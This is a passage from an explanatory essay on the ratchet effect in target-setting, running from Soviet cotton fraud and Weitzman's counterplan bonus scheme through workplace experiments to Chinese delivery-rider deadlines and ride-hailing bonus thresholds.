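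Uzbekistan's cotton fraud lasted longer. From the 1970s until 1983, officials there reported hundreds of thousands of tonnes of nonexistent cotton a year, and the state paid for it. Sharof Rashidov, who led the republic's Communist Party, had promised Moscow ever larger harvests, and in 1980 the reported harvest passed six million tonnes. As with the Ovruch potatoes, other organisations took part. Processing plants issued false receipts, and officials bribed textile mills to confirm receipt of cotton that never arrived. The subsequent investigation led to thousands of convictions, but its findings are somewhat uncertain because many defendants said investigators had forced them to confess.

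Moscow's demand for cotton and Rashidov's own pledges drove these targets at first. But planners who base targets on the previous year's reported output will treat a false harvest as a real one, so each year's invented cotton probably raised the next year's target. If so, planners in the later years were ratcheting up targets from output that didn't exist. It isn't clear how much of the increase came from this, because Moscow wanted more cotton regardless of what Uzbekistan reported.

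### Paying factories to tell the truth

In 1971 the Soviet government introduced a bonus scheme meant to make managers reveal what their factories could do. The planners would begin with a tentative target and a tentative bonus. The enterprise could then choose a higher or lower target for itself, which Soviet officials called a *counterplan* when it was higher. Weitzman set out the formula in 1976:

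planned bonus = tentative bonus + β × (chosen target − tentative target)

At the end of the year, the planners compared output with the chosen target:

- If output was higher, the enterprise received the planned bonus plus α for each extra tonne.
- If output was lower, it received the planned bonus minus γ for each missing tonne.

The scheme requires α < β < γ, where α is the bonus for a tonne produced beyond what the enterprise promised, β is the bonus for a promised tonne, and γ is the penalty for a promised tonne that it fails to produce. An enterprise therefore earns more for a tonne if it promised it in advance, but loses money overall on any promised tonne it fails to produce. Soviet instructions set α at least 30 per cent below β and γ at least 30 per cent above β.

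In this example, the tentative target is 100 tonnes, the tentative bonus is 1,000 roubles, and the rates α, β and γ are 7, 10 and 13 roubles. The managers know that the factory can and will make 110 tonnes, whatever target they choose.

| Chosen target | Planned bonus | Correction for making 110 | Bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | +70 | 1,070 |
| 105 | 1,050 | +35 | 1,085 |
| 110 | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 |
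| 115 | 1,150 | −65 | 1,085 |
| 120 | 1,200 | −130 | 1,070 |

A factory earns the most by reporting truthfully how much it can make. This holds at any level of output, so planners can set the rates without knowing the factory's capacity.

The scheme still works when managers are unsure of their output, as they usually are. Adding one tonne to the chosen target gains the factory 3 roubles (β − α) if it reaches the new figure and costs it 3 roubles (γ − β) if it doesn't, so its best choice is a target it has an even chance of meeting. Weitzman showed that, in general, a manager who cares only about the average bonus will choose a target with a probability of success of (γ − β)/(γ − α). If a shortfall would stop production elsewhere, the planners can raise γ to 17, and the factory will then choose a target it has a 70% chance of meeting.

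All of this holds for a single year. Suppose the planners use the chosen target as next year's tentative target and again offer 1,000 roubles for meeting it. A factory that can make 110 tonnes and chooses that target receives 1,100 roubles in the first year. In the second year it starts from 110 and receives 1,000 for the same output. If it instead chooses 100 in the first year and makes 110, it receives 1,070. It then starts the second year from 100, chooses 110 and receives 1,100. Over the two years, the factory earns 2,170 roubles by understating its capacity at first, compared with 2,100 if it is honest from the start.

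Each tonne that the managers leave out of their answer costs them β − α, or 3 roubles, this year and saves them up to β, or 10 roubles, next year. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, they gain by understating if each tonne in their answer raises the next tentative target by more than about a third of a tonne. This calculation counts only one later year, and the effect of a lower starting point may well last longer.

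Planners could base the next tentative target on output instead of the chosen target, but then the factory has a reason to make less. If it chooses 100 tonnes and makes 100, it gives up 100 roubles this year and gains 100 next year, worth about 91 today. It comes out ahead if the managers value avoiding the work of making ten more tonnes at over 9 roubles. Under the scheme, factories and planners argued over the tentative target instead, and a low one was still as valuable to the factory as before.

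Fixing the tentative targets and bonus terms for five years at a time, as the reform intended, would postpone this problem. A factory could then tell the truth for most of the period without reducing its bonuses until the next plan. The temptation to understate what it could produce would be greatest in the fifth year. If the planners based the next five tentative targets on the figure it gave that year, a factory that understated it by ten tonnes would lose 30 roubles immediately and gain 100 roubles in each of the following five years. Those gains would be worth about 380 roubles after discounting.

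Even this depended on Soviet planners keeping their promise not to change the terms, which they found hard. Weitzman noted that the instructions let them reassign targets in extraordinary circumstances, and that it was too early to know whether they were leaving the terms alone. Some enterprises seemed to have trouble understanding the scheme, and some planners weren't sure how strictly to apply it when something unforeseen happened. Gregory and Harrison trace the wider reluctance to make binding rules to Stalin, who wanted to remain free to override any plan. Officials at every level below him behaved the same way.

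Managers could judge by the recent example of a chemical works at Shchekino, south of Moscow. In 1967 the authorities promised to leave its wage fund unchanged for three years. Normally a factory that cut jobs also lost the wages for them, so it had a reason to keep workers it didn't need. Shchekino could now share much of the savings among the workers who stayed, and it cut hundreds of jobs while its output grew. In the 1970s the ministry changed the terms, and the works lost part of what it had saved.

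## Tests with workers, managers and laboratory subjects

Soviet archives can't show how much a factory would have produced if its plan had not depended on its past output. Researchers have made roughly that comparison in other workplaces and in experiments. Their estimates of the output that people hold back range from almost nothing to more than a third. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether people could see how a good performance would hurt them later.

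### Limits on the shop floor

In factories that paid by the piece, managers usually ratcheted by cutting the rate per piece. A worker paid 5 cents a piece must make 20 pieces to earn a dollar. If the rate falls to 4 cents, the worker must make 25 to earn the same dollar, so the cut works like a higher target.

In *Restriction of Output among Unorganized Workers* (1931), Stanley Mathewson collected examples of workers guarding against such cuts. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) retells one from a woodworking plant, where a bench worker found it easy to fit more brass plates than the customary number. The others warned that if the boss noticed, the whole group would have to work as fast and the rates would fall. Workers could often estimate how much they could safely produce, because they knew from experience that the company would cut a piece rate once piecework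 earnings exceeded the ordinary day wage by more than a certain percentage.

The sociologist Donald Roy recorded one such limit while working as a drill operator in an American machine shop in 1944 and 1945. In *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), Roy reports that the company guaranteed operators 85 cents an hour and that they tried never to claim more than about $1.25. One colleague explained that claiming $1.50 would bring the methods department down the next day to retime the job and halve its price. An operator who could earn $1.50 an hour would reach $10, the limit for an eight-hour shift, in six hours and forty minutes. Stopping then would reduce the shift's output by about 17 per cent.

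Roy's own hourly earnings fell into two clusters, one near the limit and one well below it. The lower cluster came from jobs priced so low that operators would barely earn more than the guaranteed wage even if they worked hard, so they took their time. That slowdown has little to do with ratcheting, so treating all of the shop's lost output as a ratchet effect would exaggerate the effect.

Workers also enforced limits on one another. In 1931 and 1932, researchers watched a group of 14 men wire and assemble telephone switchboards at Western Electric's Hawthorne works near Chicago. Roethlisberger and Dickson describe in *Management and the Worker* (1939) how the men mocked fast colleagues and punched them on the upper arm. The men shared an idea of a proper day's work, and the group held back because some feared that exceeding it would lead managers to lower the rate, though none of them had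 ever experienced such a cut.

Abeler and colleagues note that employers in the old piece-rate shops often cut rates without warning and never raised them again. They suggest that this gave the more perceptive workers a strong reason to explain the danger to everyone else. The case studies are good evidence of why workers held back and how they organised it, but not of how common holding back was, because Mathewson was looking for it and Roy studied a single shop.

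### Experiments with a planner

In the earliest laboratory tests, people chose an output from a list instead of doing work. In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) had Chinese students and managers play firms and planners. A productive firm that chose a high output in the first stage risked a tougher target in the second. Over repeated rounds, more of the productive firms learned to imitate the unproductive ones, but the change was gradual and never complete. Raising the payments fivefold made people play more strategically from the start.

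When the instructions referred openly to planners and managers instead of using neutral terms, the managers played more strategically, while the students hardly changed. The realistic wording probably helped the managers recognise a situation they knew from their jobs. But their experience did not make them better at the game overall. According to Abeler and colleagues, the managers responded less strongly than the students.

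An experiment by Chaudhuri (1998) found little holding back. Most of the productive agents revealed their productivity in the first period, but the participants playing planners rarely responded by raising their quotas. Because the agents had little to fear, the result is better evidence of lenient planners than of naive agents.

Charness and colleagues tested whether the effect persists under competition, which in theory lets able workers reveal their ability without ending up worse off. A worker chose high or low output, and the firm then set a high or low charge that the worker had to pay in the second period. Many able workers chose low output when they were tied to one firm. The effect nearly disappeared when firms competed for workers, and also when workers competed for firms.

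Choosing a low number on a form takes no self-restraint and doesn't teach people to do a job better. Cardella and Depew instead paid 229 people, mostly students, to stuff fundraising letters into envelopes for a university alumni association. Everyone worked for two ten-minute periods and earned 20 cents a letter in the first. Some kept that rate in the second period however many letters they had completed. Others knew that their rate would halve if they personally completed more than 29 letters in the first period. In the remaining conditions, people worked in groups of seven, and the whole group's rate would halve if at least four members completed more than 29.

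| Condition | People | Average letters in first period | Made 29 or fewer | Made 28 or 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate stays the same | 42 | 34.6 | 24% | 2% |
| Rate depends on own output | 45 | 29.4 | 71% | 36% |
| Rate depends on group, no discussion | 42 | 33.5 | 29% | 10% |
| Rate depends on group, after discussion | 49 | 31.7 | 53% | 37% |

Output fell 15 per cent when people's own results determined their later pay. The cluster at 28 and 29 is especially persuasive, because chance or laziness would not make so many people stop just below the threshold.

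The incentive was also unusually strong and easy to see. A typical participant who stopped at 29 gave up about $1 in the first period and kept about $4.45 in the second. Few real planners announce exactly how much output will trigger a cut, or halve the rate for a single extra letter. The experiment shows that people will hold back under a clear threat, but its 15 per cent figure is a poor forecast for a workplace with a vaguer rule.

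In a group, the same restraint usually achieved nothing. About three quarters of people exceed 29 when they work at full speed. If the other six members all work at full speed, one person's restraint has only about a one in eight chance of preventing the cut. Stopping at 29 then saves about 55 cents on average but still costs $1. Consistent with this, output in the silent groups did not differ significantly from output under a fixed rate.

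A private three-minute conversation before work began changed this. Screens hid each person's work from the others, so anyone could have agreed to stop at 29 and then kept going, but 37 per cent finished with 28 or 29 letters. This clustering was clear, though the fall in average output was only marginally significant. Workers who share a factory floor for years can watch and punish one another, which should make agreements easier to keep. But a rule that counts how many people exceed a known number is easier to coordinate around than one that uses the group's average.

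The restrained workers also produced less afterwards. In the second period, those whose rate had depended on their own output averaged 39.8 letters, compared with 44.6 under the fixed rate. Low pay might have explained the gap, since some of them were now earning only 10 cents a letter. Cardella and Depew therefore ran another condition in which all 51 participants earned 10 cents in the second period, whatever their earlier output. This group still averaged 43.6 letters. The researchers conclude that lost practice reduced later output by at least 9 per cent. This is plausible, but both of the original groups improved by about ten letters between periods. People who had begun slowly may instead have become used to a slower pace.

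If the loss does come from missed practice, the planner loses more than the output people withhold in the first period. Output also probably won't recover at once if the planner later removes the ratchet.

### Estimates from real jobs

Tree planters in Canada held back by a similar amount to the envelope stuffers. Bojilov and colleagues summarise experiments by Bellemare and Shearer (2014) and Shearer (2022) in which planters reduced their effort by around 20 per cent when a few days' results would affect their future piece rate. In one version, the rate would rise if average productivity fell short of a benchmark. In another, it started above the usual level and would fall if the planters earned too much. The planters had a strong reason to slow down, because doing so for a few days could secure better pay for much longer. The 2022 study had only 27 planters.

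The largest estimate comes from the Chilean drinks company. Bojilov and colleagues calculate that reducing supervisors' ratcheting by one standard deviation, a typical difference between one supervisor and another, raised sales by 19 per cent on average. They estimate that removing it completely would raise sales by 34 to 39 per cent, but call this an upper bound because no company could credibly promise never to use past sales when setting goals. They also checked whether the departure of certain salespeople or other changes in the reorganisation could explain the result, and the estimates held.

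An increase of more than a third would be remarkable for salespeople who already visit about 30 customers a day and spend half their time travelling between them. The 19 per cent figure is a safer guide because it describes a change of a size that many of them experienced, although it still comes from a reorganisation rather than randomly assigned goals.

The warehouse studied by Abeler and colleagues did assign its recruits at random, and the effect there was close to zero, although bonuses with fixed targets had clearly raised output. In the ten-month trial of 1,447 workers, those whose speed affected everybody's target slowed down by almost nothing in the first month and by 1.3 per cent by the end, an increase that could be due to chance. When the researchers later tested workers online, those who had been at the warehouse longer were no better at spotting the incentive to hold back.

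Abeler and colleagues repeated the button-clicking experiments with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and found similar results. When the experimenters subtracted first-round earnings from second-round pay, participants averaged 210 clicks in the periods when slowing down paid off, close to the 205 that the researchers' model predicted was best. When fast clicking instead raised the next target, the best choice was not to click at all, but participants averaged 425 clicks. These workers scored higher than the warehouse staff on the test of resisting tempting wrong answers, and they responded somewhat more to the incentive to slow down.

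This explains part of the gap between studies. The envelope experiment told people exactly where to stop, whereas the warehouse scheme reduced the value of later work in a way that was hard to notice. Abeler and colleagues point out that Chaudhuri's experiment, which had a weak result, also affected later pay indirectly, while the experiments by Cooper, Charness and their colleagues took money away from agents who had revealed high ability. Labour markets may also matter. The drinks company is Chile's largest, and its salespeople may have few comparable employers, whereas Allen and Lueck (1999) found little sign of ratcheting in American farm leases, where landowners and tenants may have had more choice.

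Macartney (2016) tested for ratcheting in schools, using a North Carolina bonus scheme that set targets for pupils' scores partly from their earlier scores. A school that teaches pupils well one year raises its own targets for the next, unless those pupils have moved to another school. Macartney compared schools that kept pupils for different numbers of years and found lower scores where the theory predicts that schools hold back more. The scores reflect many teachers' combined work, so they don't show which teachers reduced their effort or whether any did so deliberately.

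Other evidence is consistent with these findings but doesn't isolate the effect of ratcheting. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018) found that Russian serfs became more productive after emancipation, when they no longer had to fear that a landlord would respond to a good harvest by demanding more, but emancipation also changed much else. Misra and Nair (2011) studied 87 salespeople and helped their firm replace a pay scheme that had quotas and a cap on commission. Revenue rose by 9 per cent, but removing the cap would have encouraged people to sell more even if their quotas had never depended on past sales.

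### Why managers may not be holding back

Researchers usually cannot experiment with managers' pay, so many have looked at the timing of results for signs that managers were holding back. Bouwens and Kroos (2011) found that managers of retail stores who were on course to meet their annual sales target sold less in the last quarter. A manager who has already secured the bonus and wants an easy target next year would behave this way.

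Stores that start the year well can slow down relative to others for many reasons besides ratcheting. A store that has had three lucky quarters will probably have an ordinary fourth, even if nobody's effort changes. A manager who has already reached the highest bonus may relax, and one who expects to miss the target may push harder to catch up. All of this can happen even if next year's target doesn't depend on this year's sales.

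*The Ratchet Effect*, the survey study by Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, uses a mathematical model to show that earlier tests can find a ratchet effect when none exists. Their own test used surveys from 2011 to 2019 that asked managers how difficult their new targets were. After a good year, managers found their new targets easier, even though the targets were higher, which suggests that senior managers had little to fear from doing well. For example, if a manager's capacity rises permanently by ten units and the target rises by six, the manager keeps part of the benefit.

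The test depends on managers' own judgement of difficulty, which may change for other reasons, since success can make people more confident. A manager who has hidden some capacity may also do well this year, receive a modest increase and correctly call the new target easy. In the surveys, perceived difficulty fell most where successful managers had more private information about future performance, which hidden capacity could explain as well as generous planners could. It also fell more where long-term promises were more credible, which is harder to explain by hidden capacity alone.

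Research by Bol and Lill offers a similar reason why a ratchet might do little harm. According to a summary in Strategic Finance, *Reversing the Ratchet Effect*, managers who had a trusting relationship with their subordinates did not raise targets unfairly, and the subordinates kept performing after meeting their targets. But trust was not assigned at random, so managers may have trusted people who performed well all year and might have kept working hard under any manager.

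### Missed goals and false claims

Studies of cheating let people report their own results, but in the envelope experiment an experimenter counted the letters, so participants could game the system only by holding back.

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, had students make words from sets of letters over several rounds. Some had a specific goal, with or without a payment for reaching it, and others were told only to do their best. The students checked their own work, and the researchers later compared the students' claims with the words they had written. People who missed a goal were more likely to overstate their results than people told to do their best, even when no money depended on the goal. Those who fell just short were especially likely to do so.

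This supports the idea that people are tempted to lie when they narrowly miss a goal. But the experimenters chose the goal and did not raise it after a good round, so a student who claimed an extra word did not face a harder task later. The experiment therefore left out the part of ratcheting that should discourage exaggeration under a linear bonus.

Cadsby, Song and Tapon (2010) also used a word game in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* Participants made about as many words under a target bonus as under a fixed rate per word or a competition for a prize, but they falsely claimed more words under the target bonus. The study compared methods of payment instead of goals with no goals, so it is not an exact replication. It still suggests that the temptation to cheat near a target was not peculiar to the first experiment, and it supports Jensen's argument that a fixed rate per unit produces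 less gaming.

Welsh and Ordóñez (2014) came closer to testing rising targets in *The Dark Side of Consecutive High Performance Goals*. They gave participants a series of goals that stayed high, stayed low, increased or decreased, and compared them with people who were asked only to do their best. They linked a series of high goals to more cheating and argued that such goals wear down self-control.

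That explanation has since become doubtful. Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested whether using self-control on one task weakens it on the next, with more than 2,000 participants across 23 laboratories, and found almost no effect. This leaves open why participants in the earlier study cheated. They may have been tired or resentful, or may have had more chances to miss a goal.

The increasing goals were also a case of scheduled escalation. The experimenters had fixed their order, so participants could not have lowered the next goal by working more slowly or reporting honestly. Neither this experiment nor the 2004 one raised a goal because of the subject's own output. Together they suggest that hard goals can lead to false claims, which supports one step in the argument that ratcheting causes rule-breaking, but they cannot show what effect ratcheting has beyond that of hard goals.

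A direct test of whether fear of higher future goals limits exaggeration would pair participants. One person's reported score would determine their next goal, while their partner would receive the same goals but have no influence over them. Both would have the same opportunity to lie. If the first person exaggerated less than the partner, that fear would be restraining them. If the goals eventually rose beyond what honest work could achieve, researchers could also see whether the first person began to exaggerate more.

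*Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation* finds that exaggeration of economic performance in Chinese cities increases over a top official's first term and peaks in its last year. The study attributes this to competition for promotion, in which rivals reinforce one another's exaggeration. Target ratcheting should also produce this pattern, because an official who exaggerates early must meet the higher target that follows, while one who is promoted at the end of the term leaves that target to a successor.

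## Delivery and ride-hailing platforms

A food-delivery platform gives its riders a new target with every order, the time by which the meal must arrive. Meituan, the largest such platform in China, has more than five million active riders and delivers over 60 million orders a day, according to Liang, Luo and colleagues (2024) in *Meituan's Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms*. Its software assigns orders across each city every 30 seconds. If riders got faster, a system that quick could shorten their deadlines within days.

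Delivery deadlines on Chinese platforms became much shorter in the late 2010s, and many riders broke traffic laws to meet them. It is harder to establish that the riders' own speed led to the shorter deadlines.

### Sixty minutes, then 45, then 38

The best-known account is Lai Youxuan's *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*, which the Chinese magazine Renwu published in September 2020 after a six-month investigation. Chuang (2020), a collective that writes about Chinese capitalism, translated it into English.

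A former manager of a Meituan delivery station told Renwu that the company had sent three notices to speed up between 2016 and 2019. The manager recalled that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery was an hour in 2016, 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. These figures come from one person's memory, but riders elsewhere described similar cuts. A Beijing rider for Ele.me, Meituan's main rival, had always had at least 32 minutes for two kilometres until October 2019, when the app allowed 30. A Meituan rider in Chongqing saw the limit for similar distances fall from 50 minutes to 35. Across the industry, the average delivery took ten minutes less in 2019 than in 2016.

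Gig riders lost half the delivery fee for a late order. Full-time riders belonged to stations that had to keep late orders to about 3 per cent. The lowest-ranked tenth of stations in each region risked closure every year, so station managers pressed riders to hurry. One rider in suburban Shanghai rode against the traffic on almost every order and estimated that this saved five minutes each time. Another thought that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders they could deliver in a day.

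Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had spoken to nearly a hundred riders, calls this behaviour an "inverse algorithm". Sun says riders speed, run red lights and ride against traffic because they have no other way to satisfy the software that controls their working day, not because they are reckless. The Beijing rider's experience fits this account. As a newcomer, he obeyed every rule and lost pay for lateness every day. Later he was rarely late, but by then he had learned the city's roads and stopped worrying about riding against traffic.

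Sun also argues that the riders unintentionally made matters worse. Riders who hurry to avoid penalties add more short delivery times to the platform's data, and an algorithm trained on those times will set even shorter deadlines. The same process pushed the deadline past the lawful limit in the earlier invented example of a delivery platform.

### Did the software learn from violations?

Sun is right only if the software bases deadlines on recorded delivery times and doesn't exclude times that riders achieved by breaking the law. The first condition probably holds for at least part of Meituan's system, which uses machine learning to estimate how long an order will take. Liang and colleagues also describe how Meituan's engineers adjusted their route planner so that its predictions matched the routes riders followed. A planner trained this way could learn a shortcut against the traffic if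 enough riders used it. But the planner helps choose a rider for each order, and Meituan calculates the deadline separately.

Renwu gives no figures linking faster riding to later cuts in deadlines. The platforms refused to discuss their algorithms with the magazine, and one Meituan engineer called them a trade secret. Sun's argument is therefore a plausible account of how such a system could work, but it lacks direct evidence that the platforms' systems worked this way.

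Illegal routes may have shortened deadlines even if the system learned nothing from riders' behaviour. A video blogger who worked for Meituan for less than a week found that the app gave her walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic, and calculated the time allowed from the shortest route. A rider in Guizhou had a screenshot of the app sending him nearly two kilometres against the traffic. If these routes came from the map, some deadlines would have been too short to meet legally even if no rider had ever broken the law.

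Deadlines could also get shorter because deliveries became easier. With more orders and riders in each neighbourhood, a platform can more often find a rider nearby or give one rider several meals to take in the same direction. Riders also learn their area. Mao (2025), in *Faster deliveries and smarter order assignments for an on-demand meal delivery platform*, describes experience and local knowledge as overlooked factors in such deliveries.

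Better software helped too. In 2017 Meituan's engineers wrote that improved dispatching let four riders deliver as many orders as five had before. Liang and colleagues report that, after the company introduced a new dispatch system in 2019, average delivery time fell by 21 per cent and the distance travelled per order by 24 per cent. Because distance fell by slightly more than time, riders need not have gone faster. The 2019 system came too late to explain the cuts between 2016 and 2018, but its predecessors may have contributed to them.

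The notices to speed up suggest that people at Meituan decided on at least some of the cuts. Sun likewise says that the platform makes the rules and programmers carry them out. In 2016 Meituan's founder, Wang Xing, was already advertising an average delivery time of 28 minutes, and competition gave both companies a reason to promise quicker meals whatever their data showed. If managers shortened deadlines to win customers, and would have done so however fast riders were going, the cuts were not target ratcheting. But managers surely considered what riders could do, since Meituan could hardly have kept promising delivery within 38 minutes if most riders had needed 50.

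A police crackdown would provide a better test. Police in Shanghai's Pudong district made riders wear numbered vests and deducted points for traffic offences. If enforcement slowed riders down and the platforms were learning from their delivery times, deadlines in Pudong should have lengthened relative to those in neighbouring districts. Renwu's observations suggest that any such effect would have been small. On one avenue, more than 70 per cent of riders wore the vest by day, when the police were watching, but far fewer did at night. Riders lost 12 points for going without a vest and only six for running a red light, so some wore the vest but still ran red lights.

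A year after the Renwu investigation, Meituan described how it set delivery times. According to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021), the company said it calculated four estimates for every order and used the longest. A machine-learning model produced the first from the order details and local supply and demand. The other three, which Meituan called "protection times", focused on conditions in the city, the usual length of each delivery step, and distance. The company was also preparing to allow extra time for holiday rushes, extreme weather and slow restaurants, but not for every order.

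Using the longest estimate as the deadline can stop faster riding from leading to ever shorter deadlines. Suppose the model estimates 31 minutes and the protection times are 34, 35 and 36. The deadline is 36 minutes, and it stays there even if fast riding lowers the model's estimate to 28. But this works only if at least one protection time does not depend on how fast riders have been going. The estimate based on how long each step usually takes probably does, and would fall as riders took more shortcuts. A statement from 2021 also does not show how Meituan set deadlines in 2016.

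### What accident figures can show

Sun told Renwu that shorter deadlines were certainly the most important cause of the rise in accidents among riders. The magazine supported this with police figures. In Shanghai, a delivery rider was killed or injured every two and a half days on average in the first half of 2017. In Chengdu, police recorded nearly 10,000 traffic violations by riders, 196 accidents and 155 casualties in seven months of 2018. That is about three casualties every four days, although Renwu describes it as one a day.

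These figures show that delivery riders were often hurt and often broke the law, but they cannot show that the work was becoming more dangerous, because they do not include the number of riders or the distance they rode. If a city has twice as many riders as the year before, accidents may double even though each rider faces the same risk. The number of recorded violations also depends on how many police officers are looking for them.

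The accident figures also cover different groups. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reports 117 accidents, nine deaths and 134 injuries in Shanghai in 2017, but these include parcel couriers, who have different deadlines. Renwu also cites national figures for accidents involving electric bikes, which cover all users. Lai's original gives 56,200 such accidents with casualties between 2013 and 2017, but Chuang's translation gives 5.62 million.

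To measure how deadlines affect accidents, researchers would need the number of accidents per million kilometres or per million orders in cities where a platform shortened its deadlines at different times. Platforms have most of this information, since they track every rider's position. Without it, riders' accounts are better evidence than police totals, because riders can explain why they ran a particular light.

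### Longer deadlines or lighter penalties

The day after the Renwu investigation appeared, Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexible time and longer deadlines in bad weather. Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer. Many people criticised the button for making customers responsible for a problem the platform had created.

In July 2021 seven Chinese government agencies issued guidelines telling delivery platforms not to judge riders by the "strictest algorithm". Platforms were to "take the middle" instead when setting requirements such as punctuality, and to relax deadlines where appropriate. China Labour Bulletin's *Research Report on China's Food Delivery Industry* (2023) judged that regulation had come late and that companies had responded passively.

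Basing deadlines on the middle of riders' delivery times protects riders from having to match the fastest among them. Deadlines can still ratchet, because the middle time falls when most riders speed up, including by taking shortcuts. To set deadlines that riders can meet lawfully, a platform needs an estimate of how long the trip takes someone who obeys the law.

In April 2022, Meituan began setting delivery deadlines that included an estimate of the rider's waiting time at red lights, and it later extended this nationwide. A more exact version followed on 31 July 2026. Qin Shengnan (2026), in *Meituan and Suzhou Police Launch a Clock That Stops at Red Lights*, reports that the first trial covered about 1,100 junctions in Suzhou. Police supply live data from the traffic lights, and the app combines them with the rider's position to measure each wait. It then adds the full wait to the deadline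 of every order the rider is carrying.

Before this change, a rider who ran a 90-second light had 90 seconds more to spare than one who stopped, but with it both have the same margin. If the software also leaves waiting time out of the data it learns from, running a light will no longer make deliveries look faster, although riding against traffic still will.

Riders can still earn more after the change by finishing sooner and taking another order. Caijing's *Meituan Asks Riders for Suggestions on Its Red-Light Trial* (2026) describes a meeting in Beijing where a rider asked whether time at traffic lights would count towards the platform's daily fatigue limit, because he wanted to deliver and earn more. Another said he no longer had to run once he reached a customer's housing compound.

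Meituan told the meeting that, after two weeks in Suzhou, riders were running fewer red lights, most orders had gained less than two minutes, and some riders were delivering more. It gave no before-and-after rates for red-light running, and two weeks is too short to tell whether the improvement will last. *A Million Riders Will Get a Clock That Stops at Red Lights* (Lu Hanzhi, 2026) reports that the company has also said four years of allowing for red lights have not slowed deliveries. If so, riders can now meet many deadlines lawfully. Two riders told Lu that this was their experience, though Meituan had paid one of them over 500 yuan for not running lights.

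By September the trial had also reached parts of Beijing, where Meituan, JD and Taobao's delivery service (formerly Ele.me) took part. *Riders No Longer Have to Pay for Delays at Red Lights* (Han Bingzhi, 2026) reports that the extra time changes the deadline by which Meituan judges the rider but not the arrival time that the customer sees. Differences between the two times have long caused trouble, and one rider told Renwu about an angry customer whose app showed an arrival time ten minutes earlier than the rider's own deadline. Meituan says it may let customers see when their rider is waiting at a light, which would probably reduce impatient calls.

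The largest change to penalties came in November 2026. *Late Fines for Riders End as 18 Platforms Complete Algorithm Talks* (Zhao Wenqi, 2026) reports that 18 delivery, ride-hailing, freight and parcel companies had signed agreements with China's official trade union federation on working rules and algorithms. The agreements cover more than 25 million workers. Under them, Meituan and Taobao no longer deduct money for late deliveries.

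Meituan began replacing the fines for full-time riders in a 2022 trial, and in late 2024 it began testing a points system for gig riders in Quanzhou. In the current version, riders lose points when they are late, and those who run low must take training or stop receiving orders for a while. Taobao also deducts points for lateness and pays extra to riders with high scores.

Most riders now have enough points to be late occasionally without being suspended, which should make it easier for them to stop at a red light. But a rider who is one late order away from suspension may have a stronger reason to break traffic laws than before, because a day without work costs far more than half a delivery fee. How many riders are in that position depends on how quickly points return.

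None of the terms Zhao reports lengthens the ordinary deadline. A rider quoted in Yongpai's *Meituan and Taobao Abolish Late Deductions* (2026) felt calmer without the fines but still wanted five to ten more minutes per order. Platforms have loosened deadlines mainly for specific delays. Lu reports that since 2025 Meituan has judged riders on a time that excludes delays from slow restaurants, lifts in tall buildings and climbs in buildings without lifts. For riders who face none of these delays, mainly the penalty has changed.

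Yongpai also says that lateness rose by about 0.8 per cent and complaints fell by 12 per cent in some trial cities after fines ended. It gives no source for these figures and does not say which cities or platforms they cover, so they cannot be used as evidence. Meituan told Zhao only that customer experience and riders' interests had remained broadly stable during the trials.

### Do ride-hailing thresholds rise?

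Ride-hailing companies often pay drivers a bonus for completing a set number of trips within a few days. Uber calls its version Quest. Drivers in the same city can receive different offers, so Uber could raise a driver's threshold after the driver meets it. Many drivers suspect that it does, but the public evidence is mostly their testimony.

The legal scholar Veena Dubal collected such accounts in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023). One driver who was a single trip short of a bonus waited a long time in a busy area without receiving a request, and believed that Uber was holding trips back. Holding trips back would make the current target harder to reach but would not raise the next one, so it would not be ratcheting. Uber rejected Dubal's central argument and said that it does not use a driver's trip history to calculate fares. Its reply did not explain how it chooses bonus thresholds.

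Busy drivers may well receive higher thresholds than occasional ones, but this alone would not prove that meeting a threshold raises it. A company has little reason to offer a bonus for 30 trips a week to someone who already drives 80. A better test would compare drivers who just reached a threshold of 60 trips with those who stopped at 59. If the first group then received clearly higher thresholds, reaching the threshold would be the likely reason. The test would still be imperfect, since few drivers choose to stop at 59 when one more trip would earn a bonus. A company could run a more reliable test by randomly choosing which drivers' new thresholds take their last result into account.

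The exact rule also determines how a driver can keep the threshold low. If the next threshold depends on the number of trips, the driver can collect the bonus at 60 trips and then stop. If it depends on whether the driver earned the bonus, the driver must give up one bonus to keep the next within reach. This is rarely worthwhile unless the threshold would otherwise rise a lot and stay high. Either rule matters less to drivers who can switch to a rival app.

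Some bonus schemes use fixed tiers. A gig rider told Renwu that Meituan paid an extra 140 yuan a week for 140 orders and 220 yuan for 200, if 97 per cent were on time. The count reset each week. Reaching the higher tier made a rider feel pressure to reach it again, but it did not raise the number of orders required.

Drivers may also have reasons to exceed a threshold. *A Political Economy Analysis of Platform Labour Control* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026), a study of ride-hailing and taxi drivers in four Chinese cities, found that ride-hailing drivers commonly worked to maintain their account's "weight", or standing with the platform, and that their earnings did not keep pace with the extra effort. A driver who held back to keep bonus targets low would risk losing that standing. In the November 2026 agreements, the ride-hailing companies Didi and T3 accepted the local minimum hourly wage as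 a standard. This standard may reduce the loss from a missed bonus, but it does not govern how the companies set thresholds.

### How Amazon judges speed

In Amazon's warehouses, scanners record how quickly each worker picks, packs or shelves goods. Documents that The Verge published in 2019 showed that software tracked these rates and automatically generated warnings and dismissals. One warehouse in Baltimore had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in a little over a year. Amazon said that managers could override the system. Slow workers had more to lose at Amazon than in the warehouse that Abeler and colleagues studied, where nobody was dismissed for being slow.

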